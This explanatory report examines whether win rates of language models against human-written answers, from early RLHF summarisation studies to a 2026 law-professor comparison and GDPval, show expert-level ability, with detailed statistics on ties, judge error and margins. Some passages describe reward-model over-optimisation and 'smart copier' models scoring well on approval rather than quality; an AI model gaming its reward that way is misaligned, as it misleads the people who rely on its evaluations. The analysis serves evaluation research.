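# Win rates against human-written answers as evidence that AI models match experts

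## What is a win rate against human answers, and what is it said to show?

A win rate against human answers is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a language model's answer to a person's. Researchers give the model and the person the same written task, show the judge both answers, and ask which is better. Developers and researchers often cite a win rate near or above 50% as evidence that the model works at the level of a human expert.

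### One comparison from start to finish

Someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz. When the swimmers are about halfway there, the promiser picks up a bullhorn and revokes the offer. Can the winner still insist on the prize?

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) used this question and 39 others like it to compare two language models with sixteen US professors of contract law. The professors wrote the questions as examples of what first-year students ask in office hours. A professor who had not written the Alcatraz question spent about three minutes answering it in a few sentences, and was asked to look nothing up if possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, received the same question and was told to reply as a contracts professor would, ideally in about 90 words, the average length of the professors' sample answers. The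 researchers standardized the typography of the two answers and placed them side by side in random order.

Another of the professors then read both answers without knowing who or what had written them. This judge had to pick the one they would rather give to a student, and could not call a tie. If the judge picked Gemini's answer, that counted as a win for Gemini and a loss for the colleague who wrote the other answer.

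The sixteen professors made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two models' answers. In trial runs, a comparison took about 45 seconds. Gemini's answers won 75.92% of their comparisons with the professors' answers. Answers from the other model, Google's NotebookLM, which could draw on the course casebook, won 74.75%. The professors' answers won the rest.

### The parts of the measurement

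A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which, and uses that to produce text of its own. Before further training, it only continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers usually begin the further training by having the model imitate good answers that people have written or selected. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns from their choices to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. In this report, an "aligned" model means only one that has gone through both stages. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, and a win rate counts much the same kind of preference, which is one reason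 to ask what besides quality might lead people to prefer an answer.

The human baseline consists of the human answers and the conditions under which people wrote them. Salinas and colleagues asked the professors who wrote their baseline to imagine a long line of students at the door and a faculty meeting about to start. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that the developer OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, used tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. Experts wrote both baselines, but "the model beat the experts" would mean something different in each case.

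A judge may be a person or another language model. Human judges are either lay people with no training in the field or experts who practise in it. Expert judges are expensive, so researchers often use a model judge to extend a study. After the professors had finished, Salinas and colleagues used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick to judge 42,652 more comparisons, so that they could rank models the professors had never seen. Before relying on it, they checked how often its verdicts matched the professors' majority verdicts.

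Blinding means hiding from the judge which answer came from the model. Without it, the label can influence which answer the judge prefers. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students assessed legal documents labelled as human-written or AI-generated. They preferred the document labelled human 35 times and the one labelled AI 7 times, and had no preference in the other 33 cases. The practising lawyers favoured the human label less strongly (14 to 5) than the students did (21 to 2). Even a blinded judge may guess the source from the style. Salinas and colleagues kept friendly openings that praised the student's question, because many of the professors had written them too, and warned the judges not to treat them as a sign of AI.

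Some studies let the judge call a tie, so they can report two percentages. The win rate counts only outright wins, while the win-or-tie rate also counts ties. If a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40, its win rate is 40% and its win-or-tie rate is 60%. This model is at parity with the humans, because judges prefer its answer as often as the human one. Parity is at 50% when the researchers split ties evenly between the two sides or, as in the contracts study, allow none.

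### Why compare answers instead of scoring them

The main reason for asking judges which answer they prefer is that much professional work, unlike an arithmetic test, has no answer key. Salinas and colleagues point out that in law two opposing answers can both be excellent if each is well reasoned. Some of their forty questions asked only for the facts of a case, but others asked, for instance, why contract law disfavours punitive damages. Someone could write a checklist for grading a question like that, but they would have to define good judgment in advance. A judge comparing two answers can recognise a good one without defining it first.

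Choosing is also easier than scoring. A judge who scores answers out of 10 needs a settled idea of what a 7 is and has to apply it consistently. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that picking the better of two chatbot conversations doesn't require this. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), which covers subjects such as image quality, similarly argues that scoring requires careful training of the participants, whereas comparison suits people without expertise. It adds that comparison generally picks up smaller differences and can be quicker to run.

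Model judges also seem to benefit modestly from comparing items instead of scoring them. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash tried to reproduce the order in which people had rated a set of items. Each model tried once by scoring every item from 1 to 7 and once by comparing pairs. Over all pairs of items, comparison raised the models' agreement with the human ratings by between almost nothing and about four percentage points.

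Only 4 of the 15 practitioners in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) preferred comparing responses to scoring them directly. These four found it easier to state what they wanted in a sentence than to write a detailed rubric, especially for something as loosely defined as a good summary. Those who favoured direct scoring felt it gave them more control and a more detailed view of each response.

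*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, describes a deeper drawback of comparisons, which is that they only place one item above another, while ratings place each item on an absolute scale. A judge who picks the better of two poor answers records the same win as a judge who picks the better of two excellent ones. Salinas and colleagues concede that their professors may have found the models' answers merely "good enough". As a partial check, they let judges flag any answer as harmful to a student's learning. The rate of such flags was 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors, so at least the models were not winning with answers that the judges thought harmful.

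A relative measure also appeals to developers. A fixed test stops distinguishing between models once they reach the top score, but Patwardhan and colleagues note that a win rate has no such ceiling, because researchers can replace the human baseline with a stronger opponent.

### From a percentage to "expert level"

OpenAI drew the inference in its plainest form when it announced an earlier flagship model. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the company called GPT-5.2 its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level", and gave as its specific ground that the model had beaten or tied professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. Getting from a percentage of this kind to that phrase takes four steps:

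1. The judges preferred the model's answers, or liked them as well as the human ones, in this sample.
2. The judges' preference tracks quality.
3. The human answers show what experts can do.
4. The tasks stand for the expert's work.

The conclusion "expert quality" requires all four together. The contracts study is a useful case to check against them because it was done carefully and its result is lopsided.

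The preference in that study is hard to dispute. Each of the sixteen professors who acted as judges preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' in at least 56% of comparisons. The researchers had invited sixty professors, and those who didn't take part might have given a somewhat different figure, but only a very unusual sample would bring the models' win rate from three in four to below half.

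It is harder to tell whether the preferred answer is the better one, because a judge may choose an answer for being correct and clear, or for being longer, smoother or more confident. There is a serious case for trusting the professors. They ordinarily decide what counts as a good answer in contract law, and academics already rely on peer judgment for hiring and publication. Where no answer key exists, it isn't obvious who would be a better authority. Salinas and colleagues add that their judges agreed with one another more often than a shared leaning towards the models would explain, which they interpret as a sign of a common professional standard.

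That agreement suggests the professors weren't each just following individual taste. It is weaker evidence about quality, because sixteen people who all prefer longer answers would agree with each other too. A professor who decides in 45 seconds could also miss a mistake that only becomes clear when someone checks the cases.

The third step concerns the baseline. The professors wrote quickly and mostly from memory, so their answers were closer to what a student would hear in office hours than to what a professor could write with an afternoon and a library. Their results also varied widely, with one professor winning just 2.96% of comparisons against the models and the most successful winning 51.15%. "Expert level" could therefore mean the level of the average participant, which the models easily exceeded, or that of the best one, which they roughly matched. The study does not show how the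 models would have done against the professors' most careful work.

The tasks were forty short questions from one first-year course, each answered in a single reply. A student in office hours usually has a follow-up, and may not have asked the right question to begin with. Salinas and colleagues therefore claim a result only about short answers in contracts courses, and say it is no evidence about richer tutoring.

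If one of the later steps fails, the win rate supports a narrower conclusion, which can still be useful. If wins don't track quality, judges still preferred the model's answers. If the human baseline was weak, the model still beat those particular answers, and if the tasks were unrepresentative, it still excelled at those tasks. Errors can also count against the model. If a judge guesses that a machine wrote an answer and marks it down for that reason, the win rate will be lower than the answer deserves.

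### Liking the answers, their quality, and doing the job

People who cite win rates tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that judges like the model's answers as much as the experts'. A stronger claim is that the model's answers are as good as the experts'. The strongest is that the model could do the expert's job.

A win rate alone can show which answers the judges preferred. Showing that AI answers are as good as an expert's also requires judges whose preferences track quality and human answers that fairly represent what experts can do. The contracts study mostly keeps to the claim about preference. Its title uses the word "prefer", and Salinas and colleagues say that they measured which response an expert would choose to deliver, and that their results do not prove that students would learn more. Stanford Law School's news item about the study has a bolder headline, *AI Outperforms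 Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. It rests on the same comparisons, but "outperforms" means that the AI did better work, which preferences alone do not establish.

The claim about the job is stronger still. It needs tasks that represent the work, and it also needs evidence about what happens before and around those tasks, which comparing finished answers cannot supply. OpenAI made this point when it launched GDPval, writing in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that few jobs consist only of tasks that someone could put in writing. Its example was a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. A judge comparing two briefs cannot tell which writer would have had that conversation, or would have realised that the client needed something else.

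Press coverage doesn't always make that distinction. Axios ran its story on the launch under the headline *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, when the best model had won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The article later quotes OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, who expected the models' economic value to come from their use "as a complement to workers".

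## How did aligned models come to be scored against human writers?

Researchers first compared models with human writers to find out whether a new way of training worked. Most of this work happened between 2020 and 2023, and the models are long obsolete. But later comparisons with professionals use much the same method and have some of the same problems.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Researchers used to score a model's summary mainly by counting the words and phrases it shared with a human-written one. This measure treats the human text as the right answer, so a model can at best match it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues instead asked people which of two summaries was better, so a model's summary could beat a human-written one.

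The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took their human baseline from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They kept about 123,000 posts with such summaries, roughly two thirds of them about relationships. One poster summed up his post as "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", followed by a request for advice. A model's summary of the same post began "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach".

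The models first learned to imitate the posters' summaries and then went through RLHF, in which a reward model (a model that predicts people's choices) scored their summaries.

After this second stage, judges preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate 43% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation training pushes a model to reproduce poor human summaries along with good ones. Training on preferences can teach a model to avoid the poor ones. When judges rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave full marks to 23% of the posters' summaries and 45% of those from a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters.

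The models' summaries were also longer, so the researchers estimated what the judges would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. This adjustment lowered the preference-trained models' scores by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model, so length explains only part of their lead over the posters. The posters had not been chosen for their skill at summarising, however, so the result was good evidence for the training method but did not show how the models compared with expert writers.

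### Answers with sources

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied the method to open-ended questions in *WebGPT*. They gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, a text-only web browser and trained it to search, quote passages and write a paragraph-length answer with references. The questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors, most of them with a degree, demonstrated the task by answering questions in the same browser, which took about 15 minutes per question. Contractors also compared pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learned from their choices. In the final test, the best version of the model wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest.

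Judges preferred this model's answers to the contractors' answers 56% of the time. In a separate comparison, new judges preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues trusted the first figure more, although the second was higher. The contractors' answers had references, like the model's, so judges could see whether a source supported a claim. The researchers removed references for the Reddit comparison because Reddit answers don't usually have any. The judges in the first comparison also had detailed instructions, which made it clearer what a preference meant. The contractors wrote in a style similar to the model's, so their answers were harder to tell apart from it. The Reddit writers often had a different aim, since people go to that forum for original, simplified explanations, which the judges weren't looking for. Many questions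 there also attract only a few low-effort replies. Together, the choice of opponent and the judging conditions changed the same model's score by 13 points.

Nakano and colleagues took the 56% win rate to demonstrate "human-level usage of the text-based browser". This is an early example of inferring human-level ability from parity with human writers. The researchers had reason to limit the claim to browser use, because the same model did worse than people on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, where it gave true answers 75% of the time.

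### Hired writers

OpenAI's next well-known study in this line compared models only with other models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a direct forerunner of ChatGPT, and reported that judges preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The study's standard baseline was also a model, trained only to imitate example answers. Contractors wrote answers for training, but judges did not compare the models' answers with them. InstructGPT's win rates therefore can't support a claim about human experts.

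Anthropic, another developer, did compare its models with human writers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired freelance writers on Upwork who had good reviews and a record of successful work. The writers composed what they considered fairly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the assistant's last reply and had their models write replacements, generating 17 for each conversation and using the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers then ranked the models' replies alongside the writer's.

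The crowdworkers preferred answers from a model trained to be both helpful and harmless over the writers' answers 56% of the time. For a model trained only to be helpful, the figure was 51%. Bai and colleagues concluded that the models were roughly comparable to the writers, but they advised caution. The writers had also made up the questions, many of which were "softball questions" that suit a model. Many of the conversations also seemed unrealistic, since nobody would get much practical value from that kind of help. The researchers thought they could easily have found questions on which people would do better, and they expected that a capable human assistant, working over chat under the same constraints, would still be far more useful than the models.

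Readers can also miss a model's mistakes, as one of the researchers' examples suggests. A writer asked for the origin of the word "gaol", an old spelling of "jail", and the model gave a fluent answer with subtle mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would miss without a reference book. They warned that human feedback no longer properly penalises errors that subtle. Their warning concerned training, but a reader who misses a mistake while helping to train a model will also miss it when comparing the model's answer with a writer's.

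### A routine score for training methods

Other researchers soon used wins over human-written texts to show that their own training methods worked. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method for training a model on people's written comments about summaries. A model trained on only 100 comments wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take five points. In the same test, people preferred InstructGPT's summaries to the human-written ones 35% of the time and GPT-3's 19% of the time.

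*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) illustrates how the score became routine. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation: Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 days of graphics-processor time for their larger model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the answer people preferred more likely and the rejected one less likely.

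To test whether DPO worked as well as reinforcement learning, the researchers went back to the Reddit posts and the posters' summaries. This time GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judged the summaries. It preferred the DPO model's summaries to the posters' about 61% of the time, and those of a model trained with reinforcement learning 57% of the time. The researchers were interested in the four-point gap between the two methods. They used the posters' summaries only as a common baseline, and for that purpose it hardly matters how good the summaries were.

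The 61% isn't comparable with the identical score of OpenAI's small model in 2020, because GPT-4 judged the former and people judged the latter. When the DPO researchers checked GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of summaries from the two rival methods, it agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). They also found that GPT-4 tended to pick longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they changed its instructions to include concision. But models wrote every summary in this check, so it didn't test whether GPT-4 judges human writing as people do.

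Two tests in the same study could mislead someone who saw only the words "win rate". On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the DPO model beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time. In a test of chatbot replies, the reference text was written by a model rather than a human. It came from data in which people had chosen the better of two replies, but no human judged the test itself.

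### Training and testing on the same approval

A win rate measures much the same approval that RLHF trains for, and in the Reddit study the training target and the test score were almost the same quantity. The gap between two summaries' reward-model scores represents the odds that a judge will prefer one to the other, and a one-point gap means a 73% chance that the judge picks the higher-scoring summary. The researchers set the scale so that the posters' summaries averaged zero. Training a model to score well above zero therefore comes close to training it to write summaries that judges prefer to the posters' own.

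The human writers had no comparable preparation. The Reddit posters wrote for other Reddit users and never saw the judges' criteria. WebGPT's contractors worked from criteria much like the judges', but only the model could draft 64 answers and submit the one judges would probably like best.

Training against a reward model can go wrong in two ways, and a win rate can reveal only one of them, which is that the reward model may predict the judges' preferences incorrectly. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of models to optimise the predicted score more and more strongly. At first, judges liked the summaries better. With further optimisation, their preference fell below the prediction, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. A win rate based on human judgments reveals this failure because people, rather than the reward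 model, choose the winner.

The other possibility is that the judges favour something other than quality. A win rate can't be used to detect this, because the model is trained on the same preferences that are used to score it. This happened in an earlier OpenAI project, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their models learned to summarise by copying passages from the original, and the researchers called them "smart copiers". According to Stiennon and colleagues, the people hired to judge liked copied text and rated the summaries highly, while the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor.

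For the 2020 study, the team trained its judges much more closely, using detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. The judges then agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The training closed most of the gap between judges and researchers, but it also made the researchers' own judgment the standard. They openly defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments".

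A good defence of this procedure is that approval was the stated aim. Ouyang and colleagues write that their training fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their judges and themselves, rather than to human values in general. If a developer wants summaries that readers like, asking readers is the right test. Training on readers' choices is also fair, as long as the test uses new posts.

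Ouyang and colleagues also tested their model on a second group of judges, who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. In another check, they divided the original judges into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for judges whose choices had been used in training. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to the judges. The 69% for WebGPT against Reddit answers also came from new judges, who hadn't seen the detailed instructions.

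These results are convincing evidence that the models hadn't merely learned the quirks of particular people. They don't rule out a taste or blind spot that nearly everyone shares, because new judges would share it too. A fresh group of readers would probably also have missed the mistakes about "gaol". The new InstructGPT judges came from the same suppliers as the old ones and were comparing models with other models. The circularity does little to weaken the claim that people like the model's answers, but the claim that the answers are as good as an expert's needs some evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of preference.

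### From reference texts to recruited professionals

The human writers also changed over these years. The Reddit tests used summaries already in the dataset, whose writers didn't know their work would be compared with a model's. The WebGPT contractors and Anthropic's Upwork writers wrote specifically for the comparisons, and their employers had vetted their work. But they were generalists, and the Upwork writer who explained fracking to an imaginary user began by admitting to not knowing exactly how it works.

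Later studies recruited people for their expertise. GDPval, in 2025, took its human answers from professionals in the occupations it covered, and the 2026 contracts study had law professors both write the answers and judge them. The purpose had also changed from ranking training methods to comparing models with experts. A researcher can rank two training methods using any fixed opponent, even a weak one, but the result of a comparison with experts depends on how well the experts wrote.

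## What does the percentage measure?

Researchers with exactly the same verdicts in front of them can report win rates 15 points apart, depending on how they count ties.

### Ties

Suppose a model wins 35 of 100 comparisons with experts, ties 15 and loses 50. The second column of the table gives the win rate under four counting rules. The third gives the rate under the same rules if the researchers add 100 easy tasks, on which the model wins 10, ties 80 and loses 10.

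| Counting rule | 35 wins, 15 ties, 50 losses | With 100 easy tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| Only wins count | 35% | 22.5% |
| Ties split evenly | 42.5% | 46.3% |
| Ties left out | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| Ties count as wins | 50% | 70% |

In the bottom row, the judges chose the expert's answer 50 times and the model's 35 times. A tie counts for both sides, so the model's win-or-tie rate is 50% and the experts' is 65%. The model's 50% is therefore easy to misread as parity. Likewise, the 47.6% win-or-tie rate at GDPval's launch means that graders preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons.

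The third column matters because a tie often depends more on the question than on who is being compared. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied public "arenas", websites where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Between 30% and 40% of votes were ties. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. If the same holds for comparisons with people, developers can raise a win-or-tie rate just by including more easy tasks.

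Forbidding ties doesn't completely solve the problem. Salinas and colleagues told the law professors in their study to choose by slight preference even if the choice felt like a coin toss, and expected such votes to be nearly random. If they are, the result is close to splitting ties evenly. But if judges decide close calls by habit, such as picking the longer answer, all 15 ties in the example could go to one side, and the rate could be anything from 35% to 50%.

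### Bradley–Terry and Elo

A win rate also depends on the opponents. If one model has mostly met weak writers and another mostly strong ones, their win rates aren't comparable. Researchers often deal with this by fitting a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each contestant a strength, and the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other:

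P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the two strengths, and e is about 2.718. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale. If A's rating is d points higher than B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 191 Elo points corresponds to a 75% win rate. The original Elo method updates the ratings after every comparison, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models' answers to scientific questions, avoids this by using the Bradley–Terry calculation. The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so the platform counts half of them as wins for each side.

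Both scales let researchers estimate results for pairs that were never compared directly. If model A beats a group of experts 75% of the time, and the experts beat model B 75% of the time, each result has odds of 3 to 1. The formula multiplies these odds, so A should beat B at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

This only works if preferences are transitive, meaning that if judges prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Real preferences may not be transitive, and no set of strengths can reproduce preferences that aren't. For example, judges could prefer A to B because it is more thorough, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is shorter.

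The strengths are also relative. Adding 100 points to every Elo rating doesn't change any prediction, so a model's rating in a league of models can't show how it compares with experts unless the league also includes experts. Salinas and colleagues included their experts in the league, and the best professor ranked between the two models.

### Mistakes by the judges

Judges sometimes pick the worse answer. To see what this does to a win rate, assume that one answer in each pair really is better, that the model's answer is better in a share p of the pairs, and that each judge picks the better answer with probability q. The model then collects votes in two ways. Either its answer is better and the judge is right, or its answer is worse and the judge is wrong:

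observed win rate = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Agreement between judges gives a rough idea of q, the probability that a judge picks the better answer. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, which implies that q is about 0.82. This figure is only illustrative, because GDPval counted half an agreement when one grader chose a tie and the other chose a winner. If the model's answer is really better 75% of the time, such judges will prefer it about 66% of the time, and if it is better 25% of the time, they will prefer it about 34% of the time.

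The less consistent the judges are, the closer the result gets to 50%. If two judges agree only 60% of the time, a true win rate of 25% appears as 39%. If they agree 52% of the time, it appears as 45%, and a model that is clearly worse than the experts seems nearly as good as they are. Agreement this low isn't rare. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between people on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was below 0.2 in most of its datasets of preferences between generated outputs, many of them images, video or speech. When there are two equally common verdicts, a figure below 0.2 means that people agree less than 60% of the time.

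Random mistakes can't push a win rate across 50%, so they can't explain why law professors preferred the models' answers three times out of four. If anything, they make that lead look smaller than it is. But when a developer reports that a model is below 50% and approaching parity, random mistakes make the model look closer to parity than it is.

Mistakes that favour one side are more serious, because they can move a win rate from one side of 50% to the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse a judge with two different error rates. Their example involves marking answers correct or incorrect, but the same arithmetic applies to comparisons. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer 90% of the time when it is the model's and 70% of the time when it is the expert's. A model that gives the better answer in only one pair out of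 three will then score 50%.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can work backward from the measured win rate to the true one. To measure the error rates, they need some pairs for which they already know the right verdict. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the right verdict, which is reasonable for checking a model judge against people. When the experts are the judges and there is no answer key, researchers have no right verdicts to check them against.

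Agreement between judges is a poor measure of their accuracy, since judges who share a bias also agree. Judges with different but equally reasonable tastes will disagree and seem less accurate, although none of them is making a mistake. In that case there may be no true win rate to recover, only the share of judges who prefer each answer.

The measured win rate also depends on how researchers combine votes. If each judge is right 82% of the time, the majority of three judges is right about 91% of the time. A true win rate of 75% would then appear as 66% if the researchers averaged the individual votes and as 71% if they counted majority verdicts.

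### The average expert and the best one

Most studies pool the human writers, so the overall win rate measures how the model does against a typical member of the group. For example, a model might be compared with ten experts who each write the same number of answers. If it beats nine of them 80% of the time and the best one only 30% of the time, its average win rate is (9 × 80 + 30) / 10, or 75%, even though it loses to the best expert 70% of the time.

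The average win rate is the relevant figure for someone who would otherwise get help from whichever expert was free, while someone who can choose the best specialist in the field needs the win rate against that specialist. Claiming that a model surpasses human experts also seems to require the second figure. In the contracts study, the average was about 75% and the win rate against the best specialist was about 49%.

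Researchers who pick the best expert after seeing the results tend to overestimate that person's ability, because the top score in any group is partly luck. They could avoid this by using one set of questions to identify the best expert and another to measure the model's win rate against that person.

An average win rate can hide differences between tasks. A 75% win rate may mean that the model has a three-in-four chance of winning on every task, or that it nearly always wins on three quarters of the tasks and nearly always loses on the rest. In the second case, a user who knows which tasks the model usually loses could give only those to a person.

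### How often and by how much

A narrow win and an overwhelming one count equally toward the win rate. Suppose judges scored each answer out of 100, and the model's answer scored one point higher than the expert's on 80 tasks and 20 points lower on the other 20. The model would win 80% of the comparisons, but its answers would be 3.2 points worse on average.

A model may also lose most of its comparisons by so little that nobody using the answers would care. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate GPT-5's work in the cases where it had lost to a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the professional's was stronger. The experts rated roughly 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic.

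In another 23% of cases, the second group thought GPT-5's work was better. The win rate counts all of these cases equally as losses, whether GPT-5 made a dangerous mistake or the second group preferred its work.

### Margins of error

Even with perfect judges, a win rate from a limited number of comparisons is an estimate. If the comparisons are independent, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. For a 50% win rate from 100 comparisons, the standard error is five percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

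Comparisons often aren't independent. If a task happens to suit the model, every judge who grades it is more likely to favour the model, so a fifth grading of the same task adds less information than a first grading of a new one. Ordinary question-and-answer tests can have the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test in which many questions concerned the same passage, and accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

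GDPval also has several gradings per task. The researchers took three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks, and three graders judged each output, which makes nine gradings per task and 1,980 per model. A standard correction divides the number of gradings by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of gradings per task and r is the correlation between gradings of the same task. If r were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the divisor would be 3.4, and the 1,980 gradings would give as much information as about 580 independent ones. The margin of error around a 50% result would grow from about two percentage points either way to about four.

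The margin of error is much wider for a single occupation. Each occupation has five tasks in this set, and so 45 gradings per model. On the same assumption, these give as much information as about 13 independent comparisons, with a margin of about 27 points either way. Hiring more graders would help only a little, because even unlimited gradings of the same 220 tasks would give no more information than about 730 independent comparisons.

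The same issue affects the contracts study. Its confidence intervals for the win rates are probably too narrow, because they depend only on the number of wins and comparisons, although the professors saw the same answers repeatedly. This hardly matters here, because even if the study's forty questions had produced only forty independent comparisons, a 75% win rate would have an interval of roughly 62% to 88%, still well above 50%.

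The human writers and judges are samples too. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about contracts professors in general have a sample of sixteen, however many comparisons those professors make. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual correction for grouped data tends to understate the error when there are few groups. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly notes that when models judge a test, collecting more test items can't remove the error from disagreement between judges.

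Using one model judge for thousands of comparisons can make a result look far more precise than it is. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated the error from the choice of model judge and the wording of its instructions, and found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications. The problem worsened with more data, because the confidence interval kept narrowing around a figure that would have changed with a different judge or different instructions.

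### Showing that a model is no worse

A developer who claims parity has to show that any remaining gap is small, not just that the difference from 50% was statistically insignificant. If a model wins 45 out of 100 independent comparisons, the confidence interval for its win rate is about 35% to 55%, which includes both parity and losing nearly two comparisons out of three.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for how many comparisons researchers need to detect that a win rate differs from 50%. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary significance test, they need about 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the true rate from 50%. If the true rate is 45% or 55% (δ = 0.05), that is about 1,050 comparisons. Lee concludes that when a smaller study finds no difference, the likely reason is often too little data rather than equal quality.

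Non-inferiority testing, a method used in drug trials, reverses the burden of proof. Researchers assume that the model is worse by at least a chosen margin, and they drop that assumption only if the results are clearly incompatible with it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines this margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. Researchers must choose it before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick whatever margin the model met.

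Take a margin of five points, so that the researchers want to rule out a true win rate of 45% or lower. They accept a 5% risk of passing a model whose true rate is 45%, and they want an 80% chance of passing one that is truly at parity. The number of independent comparisons they need is

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.05² ≈ 620

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.842 to the 80% chance. With nine gradings per task and a correlation of 0.3, the researchers need 3.4 times as many, or about 2,100 gradings across about 235 tasks. GDPval's 220 tasks would fall just short. If the model were slightly worse than the experts, with a true rate of 48%, the same test would take about 1,700 independent comparisons, because the true rate would be closer to the one they want to rule out.

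Poor judges make this test easier to pass, which is a serious weakness. If all the judges tossed coins, every model would win 50% of comparisons on average, and even a terrible model would pass with enough comparisons. With judges like GDPval's, who pick the better answer about 82% of the time, showing that they prefer the model's answer at least 45% of the time only shows that it is actually better at least about 42% of the time. A non-inferiority result therefore needs separate evidence that the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers could get it by mixing in some deliberately flawed answers and checking whether the judges reject them.

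### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use similar reasoning to ask whether a model can replace human judges or annotators (people who label data). Passing their test does not show that the model's own answers are as good as an expert's.

Calderon and colleagues use "winning rate" to mean the share of human labelers a model could replace, not how often judges prefer its answers. In their test, the model and at least three people label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. The researchers leave out one person at a time and check whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the person they left out. The model gets some leeway because it is cheaper, and it gets more when it would replace experts than when it would replace crowdworkers. It passes if it meets this standard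 against at least half of the people.

The method's main advantage is that it measures the model against what people achieve. If a judge matches the majority 68% of the time, we need to know how often a human judge does so to tell whether that is reliable. In the original tests, at least one of the six models passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of instructions. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations. It is also the dataset most like the comparisons behind a win rate.

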